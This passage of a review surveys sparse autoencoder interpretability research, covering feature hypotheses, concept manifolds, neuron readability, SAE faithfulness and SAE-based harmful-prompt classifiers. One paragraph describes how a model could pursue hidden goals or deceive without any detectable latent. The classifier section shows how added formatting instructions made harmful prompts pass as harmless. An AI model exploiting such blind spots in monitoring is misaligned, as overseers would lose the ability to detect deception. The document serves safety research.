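This is a problem for SAEs because an SAE's size affects how it divides activations into features. Smith imagined a model with three directions for colours and three for shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, and a red circle activates two of them. But an SAE with room for nine latents could learn one for each combination. Training penalises the total strength of the active latents. If the six directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, a red circle adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty when it activates two latents, but only √2, about 1.41, when it has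 its own latent. So training can favour the nine latents, although the model has six features. Leo Gao of OpenAI had noted that an SAE with unlimited width could give every data point its own latent. Smith compared this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't understand why the result isn't a number system.

Some directions might have a clear function in the network but no meaning that anyone could find by reading the text that activates them. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had something similar, the latent for it might activate on passages that have nothing in common. Smith met a milder version of this problem while studying how small models handle relative clauses. He found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages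 that activated them most suggested something more specific. Following Wittgenstein, he concluded that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that this use may vary with context.

### Knowledge without a representation

Smith's other main argument came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had attacked the assumption that a system can only use knowledge it represents explicitly. If a chess player works out where a knight can go by consulting a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how they work out where it can go in the picture. If they use another representation, the same question comes up again, so at some point a mechanism must produce legal moves without consulting one. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A network could have it in the form of many small heuristics that together never move a knight illegally, and then it wouldn't need a direction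 for the rule.

AlphaZero is a more extreme case. It might choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found that the chosen move led to better positions on average. The reason for that choice may not be represented anywhere in the system. Smith would have been fairly surprised to find such a literal search inside a language model, but the example shows that a system can make good decisions without explicit reasons for them.

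Smith was most concerned about goals and deception. Bacteria behave as though they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, but they don't represent that goal anywhere. If a model pursued a goal in this way, researchers could examine all its latents without finding the goal. Finding a latent for deception would still be useful evidence that something is there, but failing to find one would not show that the model is honest. Charbel-Raphaël had argued that even a complete list of features would not reveal dangerous combinations of them, and Smith's argument implies that a complete list may not exist.

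### Can anyone test it?

Most commenters liked the essay, but some wondered what would count as evidence. If researchers can't make sense of some part of a model, the strong claim might be false, or that part might consist of directions whose meaning no person would recognise. One commenter thought existing techniques couldn't distinguish these possibilities, and another asked what experiment could, even in principle.

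Smith replied that somebody could find a structure that the model clearly uses but that doesn't fit the picture of separate directions. He thought Engels and colleagues had already done this by showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. He admitted that a defender could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he called a common move, and that vague claims are hard to disprove.

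A commenter suggested that MLPs, the layers that contain a model's neurons, were an obvious counterexample because their operations are not linear. Smith called this the most straightforward interpretation. He thought *Toy Models of Superposition* had encouraged people to explain these layers in terms of directions and to treat whatever didn't fit as noise. The commenter also pointed out that the hypothesis has almost no content if the steps between one set of directions and the next can be arbitrarily complicated. Another reader suggested that directions are to be expected because a layer that has to make a yes-or-no decision has a boundary between the two answers, and a direction at right angles to that boundary. Smith thought that theory could make directions plausible, but that the best evidence was the number of robust examples people had found.

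Smith replied that if a model has one true set of features, SAEs that are large enough and well enough tuned should converge on it, perhaps with a sudden change in the results. He knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the number of San Francisco latents kept increasing as the SAE grew, which doesn't look like convergence either.

Posts from 2024 became eligible for LessWrong's annual review at the end of 2025, and Smith reviewed his own. He wrote that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. In a separate comment, he said he had been hedging to avoid writing a post about why SAEs were doomed. He now thought the regress in the chess example had probably always ruled out any version of the hypothesis in which each feature has its own meaning. The regress is that if a model understands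 a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He found it more defensible to say that models work in directions without taking a position on what the directions mean, but he was sceptical of that too. He thought the belief he had attacked, which he called "SAE realism", had become much less common, though probably not because of him. People still found SAEs valuable for exploring and debugging models, and he considered this a better use than searching for a model's true variables.

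The regress argument doesn't quite justify the stronger title. It shows that an explanation in terms of features has to end somewhere, but what lies beyond that point could be most of a language model or very little of it. One commenter wondered whether anyone could build even a toy model that represents something only tacitly, and nobody in the discussion produced one. Since then, the best evidence against the strong hypothesis has come from the shapes that concepts form in activation space.

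### The days of the week

Sunday comes just before Monday, so a straight line can't keep every day of the week next to its neighbours. A circle can, but then you can't identify the day by measuring along a single direction. Along Monday's direction, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, found shapes like this for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They call the shapes manifolds, meaning smooth curves and surfaces with few dimensions. The model seems to use them, because when the team gradually moved an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly.

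An SAE can break up a circle in more than one way. Suppose a model stores the days on a circle of radius 1 around the point (1, 1), with Monday at (2, 1), Tuesday at (1.62, 1.78) and Sunday at (1.62, 0.22). Two latents with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild every day exactly, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Neither latent has a sensible label, since the first is exactly as active on Tuesday as on Sunday. The SAE could instead have seven latents, each pointing at one day, which the team calls shattering. These would be easy to label, but you couldn't learn from any one of them that the days form a cycle.

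The penalty on total strength favours shattering here, as it did with the red circle. Representing Tuesday with the two shared latents takes a total strength of 1.62 + 1.78 = 3.40. With a latent of its own, it takes 2.41, its distance from the origin.

Real SAEs fell in between. The team trained five SAE designs on one layer of Llama and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. When they rebuilt each manifold from a growing number of latents, the reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. Many partly redundant latents each covered a stretch of the manifold, a pattern the team calls dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had latents for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. An accurate label such as "years ending in 7" might not reveal that the model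 has a timeline.

If this is right, a list of latents is not a list of a model's concepts, however long it is. But the information isn't lost. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by which ones tend to be active together and which tend not to be. The groups recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, along with one nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They also tried the more obvious method of grouping latents by how similar their directions are, which earlier work had used, but it failed. The team calls its method "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to a mixture of things and muddle the groups. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, still describes SAEs as useful within their limits. It also says the company is developing new designs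 to find manifolds directly, so Goodfire has some stake in the conclusion that a list of directions isn't enough.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain several earlier disappointments with SAEs. Two training runs could produce different latents because there are many ways to divide the same curve among latents. Steering with one latent could fail because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't rerun the failed experiments to see whether groups of latents do better.

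The circle refutes the strong hypothesis if each feature has to be a single direction. A defender could say that a feature is a small group of directions, the kind of looser definition Smith had expected. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar definition in their mathematical model, where an activation is still a sum of a few items from a large set, but the items are curved. They don't claim that real networks always work this way.

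In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, also questioned whether the effects of directions add together. Hewitt trained a single steering direction that made a model do four different tasks depending only on its strength. Two other directions each steered the model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. Critics could object that Hewitt optimised these directions to behave strangely and that a model might never use them by itself. Hewitt saw no reason to consider SAE directions any more natural, and invited critics to define "natural" in a way that would exclude the counterexamples. The experiments are a good reason to test any steering method carefully. They are weaker evidence about how models store information when nobody is steering them, and Hewitt accepts that some directions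 may behave linearly.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged the basic reason for using SAEs, which is to separate unrelated features that networks pack into the same neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that networks mostly don't pack features this way, and that researchers can study the neurons directly. Cammarata had helped create the view he was rejecting. In 2019, he and Olah found the first supposed case of this packing, called superposition, in the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he has never seen a second example.

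He blames the other unreadable neurons in InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements developed since, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

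His numbers for language models are less firm. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a "neuron pole". In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. He argues that much of what looks like a mixture is a neuron that has come to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

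Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too seriously. The figure depends on how many weak activations you count and on what you count as one thing, the problem Smith raised about dogs and greyhounds. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because someone can tell a story that connects them, then many neurons will count as having one job.

The numbers also don't show whether superposition exists. Bricken and colleagues' single-neuron argument was one example of polysemanticity without it, and an earlier forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives others. Two features could be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Neurons can also be readable while features overlap elsewhere in the model. Superposition is at least feasible. *How Many Features Can a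 Language Model Store*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that if only $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, about $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to store all of them as directions. By that formula, doubling the number of neurons squares the number of features that fit, for a fixed $k$. However, the proof doesn't show that training makes networks store features this way.

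In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed paper from Goodfire, followed Cammarata's essay in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From these descriptions, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage.

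These results are good, but the tests leave room for doubt. The 95% comes from telling passages that activate a neuron apart from random text, which is much easier than telling them apart from similar passages. When the judge model simulated a neuron's activity token by token, it recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, and that figure covers only the places where the neuron was strongly active. Greenblatt argued in 2023 that small increases in prediction error can hide the loss of abilities that separate a strong model from a weaker one, and the 2.9% rise might do so too. Tigges and colleagues make a more careful claim than the title of Cammarata's essay. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and say that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions. They identify these functions by looking at the neurons before and after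 that neuron in the network, which is close to what Smith wanted people to do with latents.

### The forum's response

Forum writers asked how far the results would generalise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which texts it was based on. testingthewaters saw the point of interpretability as anticipating surprising behaviour, and so wanted the neurons tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, glitch tokens and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A simple test would be whether an explanation helps you predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

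inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. Larger models could manage with a smaller share of their neurons for the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is a lot to read even if each neuron has a perfect label. The post also noted that Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons, which is active on every token, out of their test. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the original figure implies. This was a test of sparsity and not of meaning, and inneratom-ai promised a separate study of the 90% claim.

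Some of the support came from Anthropic, the company most associated with SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron they describe is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the Gospels, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which tests neurons on safety tasks, reports that they steer models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they too fall short of Casper's baselines.

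If Cammarata is right, an SAE trained on MLP neurons, like the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, solves a problem that a modern model mostly doesn't have, and adds reconstruction error. His evidence bears less on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on Claude. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

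Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also expects different parts of a model to need different tools. According to the notes for *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he considers the MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but for the residual stream he favours a method that looks for whole groups of dimensions. If he is right, SAEs aren't the best tool for either.

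## How faithful are sparse autoencoders to the model?

Even if a model has no single correct list of features, SAEs can differ in how much of the model's behavior they preserve. You can test this by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the model runs. The later layers then compute without whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the model gets worse at predicting text.

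### How much of the model is lost?

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, that the damage was much worse than many people outside the field realised. Bushnaq estimated that putting one of the best SAEs into a single layer usually left a model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing how latents in different layers affect each other requires SAEs in several layers at once, which could increase the damage.

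Papers often hid this by reporting a score called "loss recovered":

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with all of the layer's activations set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, so the denominator is very large and an SAE can easily score above 90%.

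As a made-up example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.2, of which 1.7 is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. The loss is 10 with the layer zeroed and 2.41 with the SAE, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.21/7.8, or about 97%. But the reducible loss has risen from 0.50 to 0.71, a factor of 1.42. If reducible loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.15, so that ten times the compute cuts it by about 30%, then the SAE raises the loss as much as cutting compute by a factor of $1.42^{1/0.15}$, or about 10.

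| Loss recovered | Loss with the SAE | Reducible loss | Equivalent cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.28 | 0.58 | 2.6-fold |
| 97% | 2.41 | 0.71 | 10-fold |
| 90% | 2.98 | 1.28 | about 530-fold |

The best result Bushnaq knew of was equivalent to keeping a tenth of the compute. It came from OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs kept between 1% and 10%, or less, but found most papers' scores hard to convert into compute and couldn't rule out that some SAE did much better.

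Leo Gao, the GPT-4 paper's first author, basically agreed. He called loss recovered "quite wonky" when the comparison is with a zeroed layer, and supported measuring the damage in compute. He also wanted to measure whether people can explain when each latent is active. Neel Nanda thought the problem was real, bad and easy to overlook, but pointed out that converting loss into compute requires the right scaling curve for the model, which is usually hard to find. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and wanted people to think more about downstream tasks.

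Nanda's guess is compatible with Bushnaq's numbers if the goal is discovery, but a tenfold loss is a serious problem for enumerative safety. The compute figure measures only how much worse the model gets, not in what ways. One commenter suggested running the degraded model on ordinary benchmarks, and another suggested talking to it to see what had changed. Bushnaq also warned against relying on reconstruction alone, since the model's own neurons "reconstruct" its activations perfectly.

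Some of the damage is easy to repair. Ordinary SAE training penalises errors of the same size equally, even if one ruins the model's next prediction and another makes no difference. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a term that penalises changes in the model's predictions, and used it only for the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical training run. This closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE. In the stylised case, the equivalent cut in compute would shrink from 10-fold to between 7-fold and 3.6-fold. But scores on other SAE tests rose in some cases and fell in others, so better predictions don't guarantee better latents.

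### How latents go wrong

An SAE can also reconstruct an activation well from latents that don't match the model's features. Several known defects come from the sparsity penalty, which pushes an SAE to use few latents whether or not the model itself uses few features.

The mildest is splitting, in which one concept gets several narrower latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". They didn't consider this a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to find and some people might prefer two. Splitting matters more when the general concept no longer has a latent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of an SAE that has latents for commas, periods and question marks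 but none for punctuation in general, although the model may use that category.

Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a specific latent takes over a function that seems to belong to a general one. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It stayed off for the token "short", even though the model could spell the word. The SAE had another latent for "short", whose direction included a bit of the "starts with S" direction. Switching that latent off reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the team first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

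The team then reproduced absorption with four artificial features, the first present in 25% of the examples and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Then the team made the second feature occur only together with the first, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The trained SAE switched off the first latent whenever the second feature was present, and mixed the first feature's direction into the second latent. This still reconstructs every example perfectly, with an average of 0.35 latents active, whereas an SAE with one latent per feature would have 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40.

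Any concept with special cases creates this opportunity, so more training doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others, and it was more common in larger or sparser SAEs. They considered their measure conservative, because it counts a case only if the main latent is completely off and one other latent clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption. Its example is a latent that is active on 95% of tokens starting with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. You wouldn't learn about the 5% from the passages that activate the latent most. This is especially worrying if you want a latent to detect something like deception.

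In composition, an SAE combines separate concepts that occur together into one latent. Section 3's red circle was an imaginary example. Researchers found a real one when they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. According to Chanin and colleagues, this split a latent for "Einstein" into pieces that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The name on such a latent may be accurate, but you can't tell from it which of these concepts the model is using.

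Some latents miss cases for reasons nobody has worked out. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, noticed that Anthropic's latent for Rwanda wasn't active on the word "Rwanda", and found it a bit implausible that this was really a Rwanda latent. A latent for the word itself may have absorbed this case, or the label may be wrong and the latent may represent something that tends to appear near mentions of the country. Burget also thought the latents in Anthropic's paper could be trusted only above roughly 30–40% of their maximum strength, and very few of their activations were that strong.

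### Latents that are active too often

Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and people often can't tell what those tokens have in common. You might expect a sparsity penalty to get rid of them, but the usual one doesn't look at individual latents. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, then

$$\text{L0} = \sum_i p_i$$

An SAE with ten latents has an L0 of 1 whether each latent is active on 10% of tokens or one is active on 91% and the other nine on 1% each. A penalty on L0 is the same in both cases, so an SAE can keep a latent that is nearly always active, if it helps with reconstruction, by having other latents active less often.

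In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency:

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

For latents much rarer than $p_0$, this penalty is almost the same as the old one. For much more frequent latents, the squared part makes up most of the penalty. With $p_0$ at 10% and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE with ten equal latents has a penalty of 2, while the one with a single dominant latent has a penalty of 9.3.

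The team tried this on JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent stays off until it passes a threshold learned in training. The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on a chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The high-frequency latents largely disappeared, and reconstruction got only slightly worse at the same L0. When the team weighted each latent's explanation score by how often it is active, the new SAEs tended to do better than standard JumpReLU ones, but an older design still scored best at low L0.

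A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post about this penalty, objected that the penalty was ad hoc. The ordinary sparsity penalty relates to a defined quantity, the length of a description of the activations, but the commenter saw no principled reason to care how activity is spread across latents. The frequent latents might together cover a part of activation space that the model uses all the time. If so, breaking them up would make the SAE less faithful even if it improved the scores.

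The researchers had made much the same point in their conclusion, which the commenter admitted missing. One of them replied that something like this was pretty plausible and that they were offering an idea, not a method they were confident in. Another defended ad hoc training methods, saying they have often worked surprisingly well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed, but didn't think explanation scores measured what people care about robustly.

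The formula partly supports the commenter. With the same settings as before, a latent that is active on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 3.0. If ten latents divide those tokens equally, their total penalty is 0.75. The SAE can therefore reduce the penalty by splitting one obscure latent into ten obscure latents, which Smith and colleagues described as sweeping the problem under the rug.

Later evidence suggests that many frequent latents were worth keeping. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the part of activation space that these latents cover and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no high-frequency latents. When they instead removed the space covered by an equally large set of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned frequent latents again, so these latents reflect something in the model's activations and aren't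 just an accident of training. Rajamanoharan, who had helped design the penalty, was a co-author.

Sun and colleagues also worked out what some of them do. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence or paragraph, which is information a model always needs. One, active on 16% of tokens, affects how likely the model is to produce tokens starting with R. A pair relates to how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. A few seem to follow the text's main topic, so their meaning changes from one text to the next. Smith had suggested in 2024 that a feature's meaning might change in this way.

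Most of the frequent latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents for what may be one line. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that two training runs with different random starting points find the same region of activation space but different latents within it. So the region seems to be real, but there is little reason to treat any one of these latents as a unit of the model.

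### Readable latents from random networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, January 2025) cast doubt on the evidence that latents are meaningful at all. The team replaced the weights of open language models from the Pythia family with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting models. A language model then explained 100 latents from each SAE, and the team scored each explanation by how well it predicted where the latent is active. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. As a control, the team fed a trained network random noise in place of each token, and the scores were close to chance.

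If an SAE finds readable latents in an untrained network, they are weak evidence about what a trained model has learned. Some people compared the result to a famous study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect activity in a dead salmon. One LessWrong reader asked how much weight to give the "dead salmon" news, since it seemed unlikely that so many talented researchers had been mistaken.

Commenters replied fairly calmly, pointing out that researchers had been running this control since 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model. Many of that SAE's latents were for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary passages, and the team couldn't make sense of them. Single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, because a language model can predict them from just "active on the word 'nature'". An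 SAE can therefore get a high average score even if its latents only detect individual words. One commenter had earlier found a latent that tracks position in the text, and didn't expect a random network to produce one.

Heap and colleagues have data that fit this explanation. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect if they represented more abstract things. In random models, latents in every layer mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores alone don't show that an SAE has found learned features, and they recommend routine comparisons with random networks. In their 2023 control, Bricken and colleagues found that the scores did separate trained from random networks, but this doesn't undermine that advice, because their model had only one layer and the difference shrinks as models get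 larger.

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the encoder's weights or the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder's directions could change but had to stay close to their starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of precise edits to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

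The third version is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to its starting point. That is a strong match in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. This version could therefore still learn a lot, so its good results are weak evidence that training doesn't matter. The two stricter versions are a better test, and researchers could run them on any new SAE design.

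### What have newer designs fixed?

The most successful attempt to repair the latents themselves is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues, who include Nanda, choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and train one SAE to rebuild each activation several times, first from only its first $m_1$ latents, then from its first $m_2$, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

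$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(j)} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}^{(j)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ latents. A separate rule limits how many latents can be active.

The paper's example of absorption is the name "Lily". In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

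With nesting, this increases the reconstruction error. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of a "female" direction and a "Lily" direction, which are perpendicular and each of length one, and that the smallest group of latents has room only for "female". If that latent is active, the reconstruction from the smallest group has a squared error of 1, because it lacks only the "Lily" part. If the latent is off, the error is 2. An ordinary SAE can switch it off without adding error, because the "Lily" latent can supply both parts.

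On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 latents active per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and composition than ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction. Their scores on practical tests tended to hold steady or improve as they got larger, while other designs' scores often fell. Bussmann and colleagues took this as a sign that problems people had considered fundamental might have simple solutions. Google DeepMind's team was cutting back its SAE research at the time, but Smith and colleagues singled out Matryoshka SAEs as a fairly small change that had made substantial progress.

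Results from *SAEBench* agree, but they aren't independent evidence, because Karvonen was the lead author of *SAEBench* and co-wrote the Matryoshka paper. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the *SAEBench* results as showing that the Matryoshka design substantially reduced splitting, absorption and composition, but notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs find the same latents. *HiPACE* (2026), a mathematical analysis of absorption, adds that even the first latent needn't align with the general concept. Proving that it does requires an extra assumption about the data or the training.

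Korznikov and colleagues report the least encouraging result. They trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But Matryoshka SAEs and two other designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK, which allows a fixed number of latents per example, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so at least that version of the task was possible, but the other three still recovered almost none. The artificial features occurred independently, so there was no hierarchy for Matryoshka SAEs to preserve. The test does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features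 in them.

Google DeepMind has since adopted several of these repairs in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, released in December 2025. Its technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes combining Matryoshka training with an extra penalty on high-frequency latents, and finishing a few of the SAEs with a method like Karvonen's.

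Nesting latents and penalizing those that are active too often may work against each other. The forum post *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* recommends nesting because it should preserve general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech, which absorption breaks up in ordinary SAEs. Sun and colleagues found that some frequent latents track parts of speech, so penalizing every latent that is active too often could remove some of the general latents that nesting is supposed to protect.

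## Do sparse autoencoders make better classifiers?

From late 2024, several teams tested SAEs on a practical job, classification. This means using a model's activations to sort texts by some property, such as whether a request is harmful. Casper had asked for comparisons with simpler methods, and for this job there is an obvious one, the linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation $x$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

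$$s(x) = c + w \cdot x$$

A high score means the text probably has the property. Researchers usually find the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them until labelled examples with the property score high and the others score low.

An activation contains thousands of numbers, so the probe has thousands of weights and can easily pick up accidental cues. Suppose many harmless requests in the training data are questions, while every harmful one is an instruction. The probe can then improve its score by treating a question mark as a sign of harmlessness. Tests on similar data won't reveal the mistake, because the cue works there too. It shows up only on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ in kind from the training data, for example when somebody asks a harmful question.

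SAEs might help with this. If a few latents match the concepts that matter, such as danger and violence, a classifier that uses only those latents can't respond to question marks. To build one, you run the SAE on the training examples and compute each latent's average strength on the examples with the property and on those without it. You keep the $k$ latents for which the two averages differ most, and logistic regression finds weights for those alone:

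$$s(x) = c + \sum_{i \in I} w_i f_i$$

Here $I$ is the set of chosen latents and $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$. This is a $k$-latent probe. With $k = 1$, it is a single latent with a threshold.

The selection rule is crude because it compares averages and ignores how much each latent varies. Suppose one latent has an average strength of 12 on harmful requests and 9 on harmless ones, but varies so much that the two groups overlap. Another is always 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The rule selects the first latent because its averages differ by 3 rather than 2, although the second would classify perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this weakness in their own SAE probes. They add that correcting for each latent's typical strength helps probes with fewer than 32 latents, but larger probes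 do well enough without it.

Most of the studies score classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random example without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected linear probes to perform best on data like the training data, because these probes are fitted directly to the labels. But the researchers thought probes using one or a few sparse autoencoder latents might generalize better to out-of-distribution data.

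### A slight edge at Anthropic

The first encouraging results came from Anthropic in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other sets, including one written by people. They described the results as preliminary.

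The SAE classifiers did best with max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt instead of its strength on the last token. With max-pooling, they matched or slightly beat classifiers trained on raw activations when the test prompts were synthetic, and did slightly worse when the prompts were written by people. The difference was largest on prompts that the team had translated into other languages and encodings, where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations had 0.90. Smith and colleagues had hoped for this kind of out-of-distribution advantage.

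But the SAE classifier also relied on an accidental cue. In the training data, instructions about academic formatting mostly appeared in harmless prompts, so the classifier treated a latent for such formatting as a sign of harmlessness. When the team added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier judged almost all of them harmless. Using readable latents helped the researchers find the cue, but it doesn't automatically keep such cues out of a classifier, because an SAE can have a clear latent for a misleading cue as well as for the concept you want.

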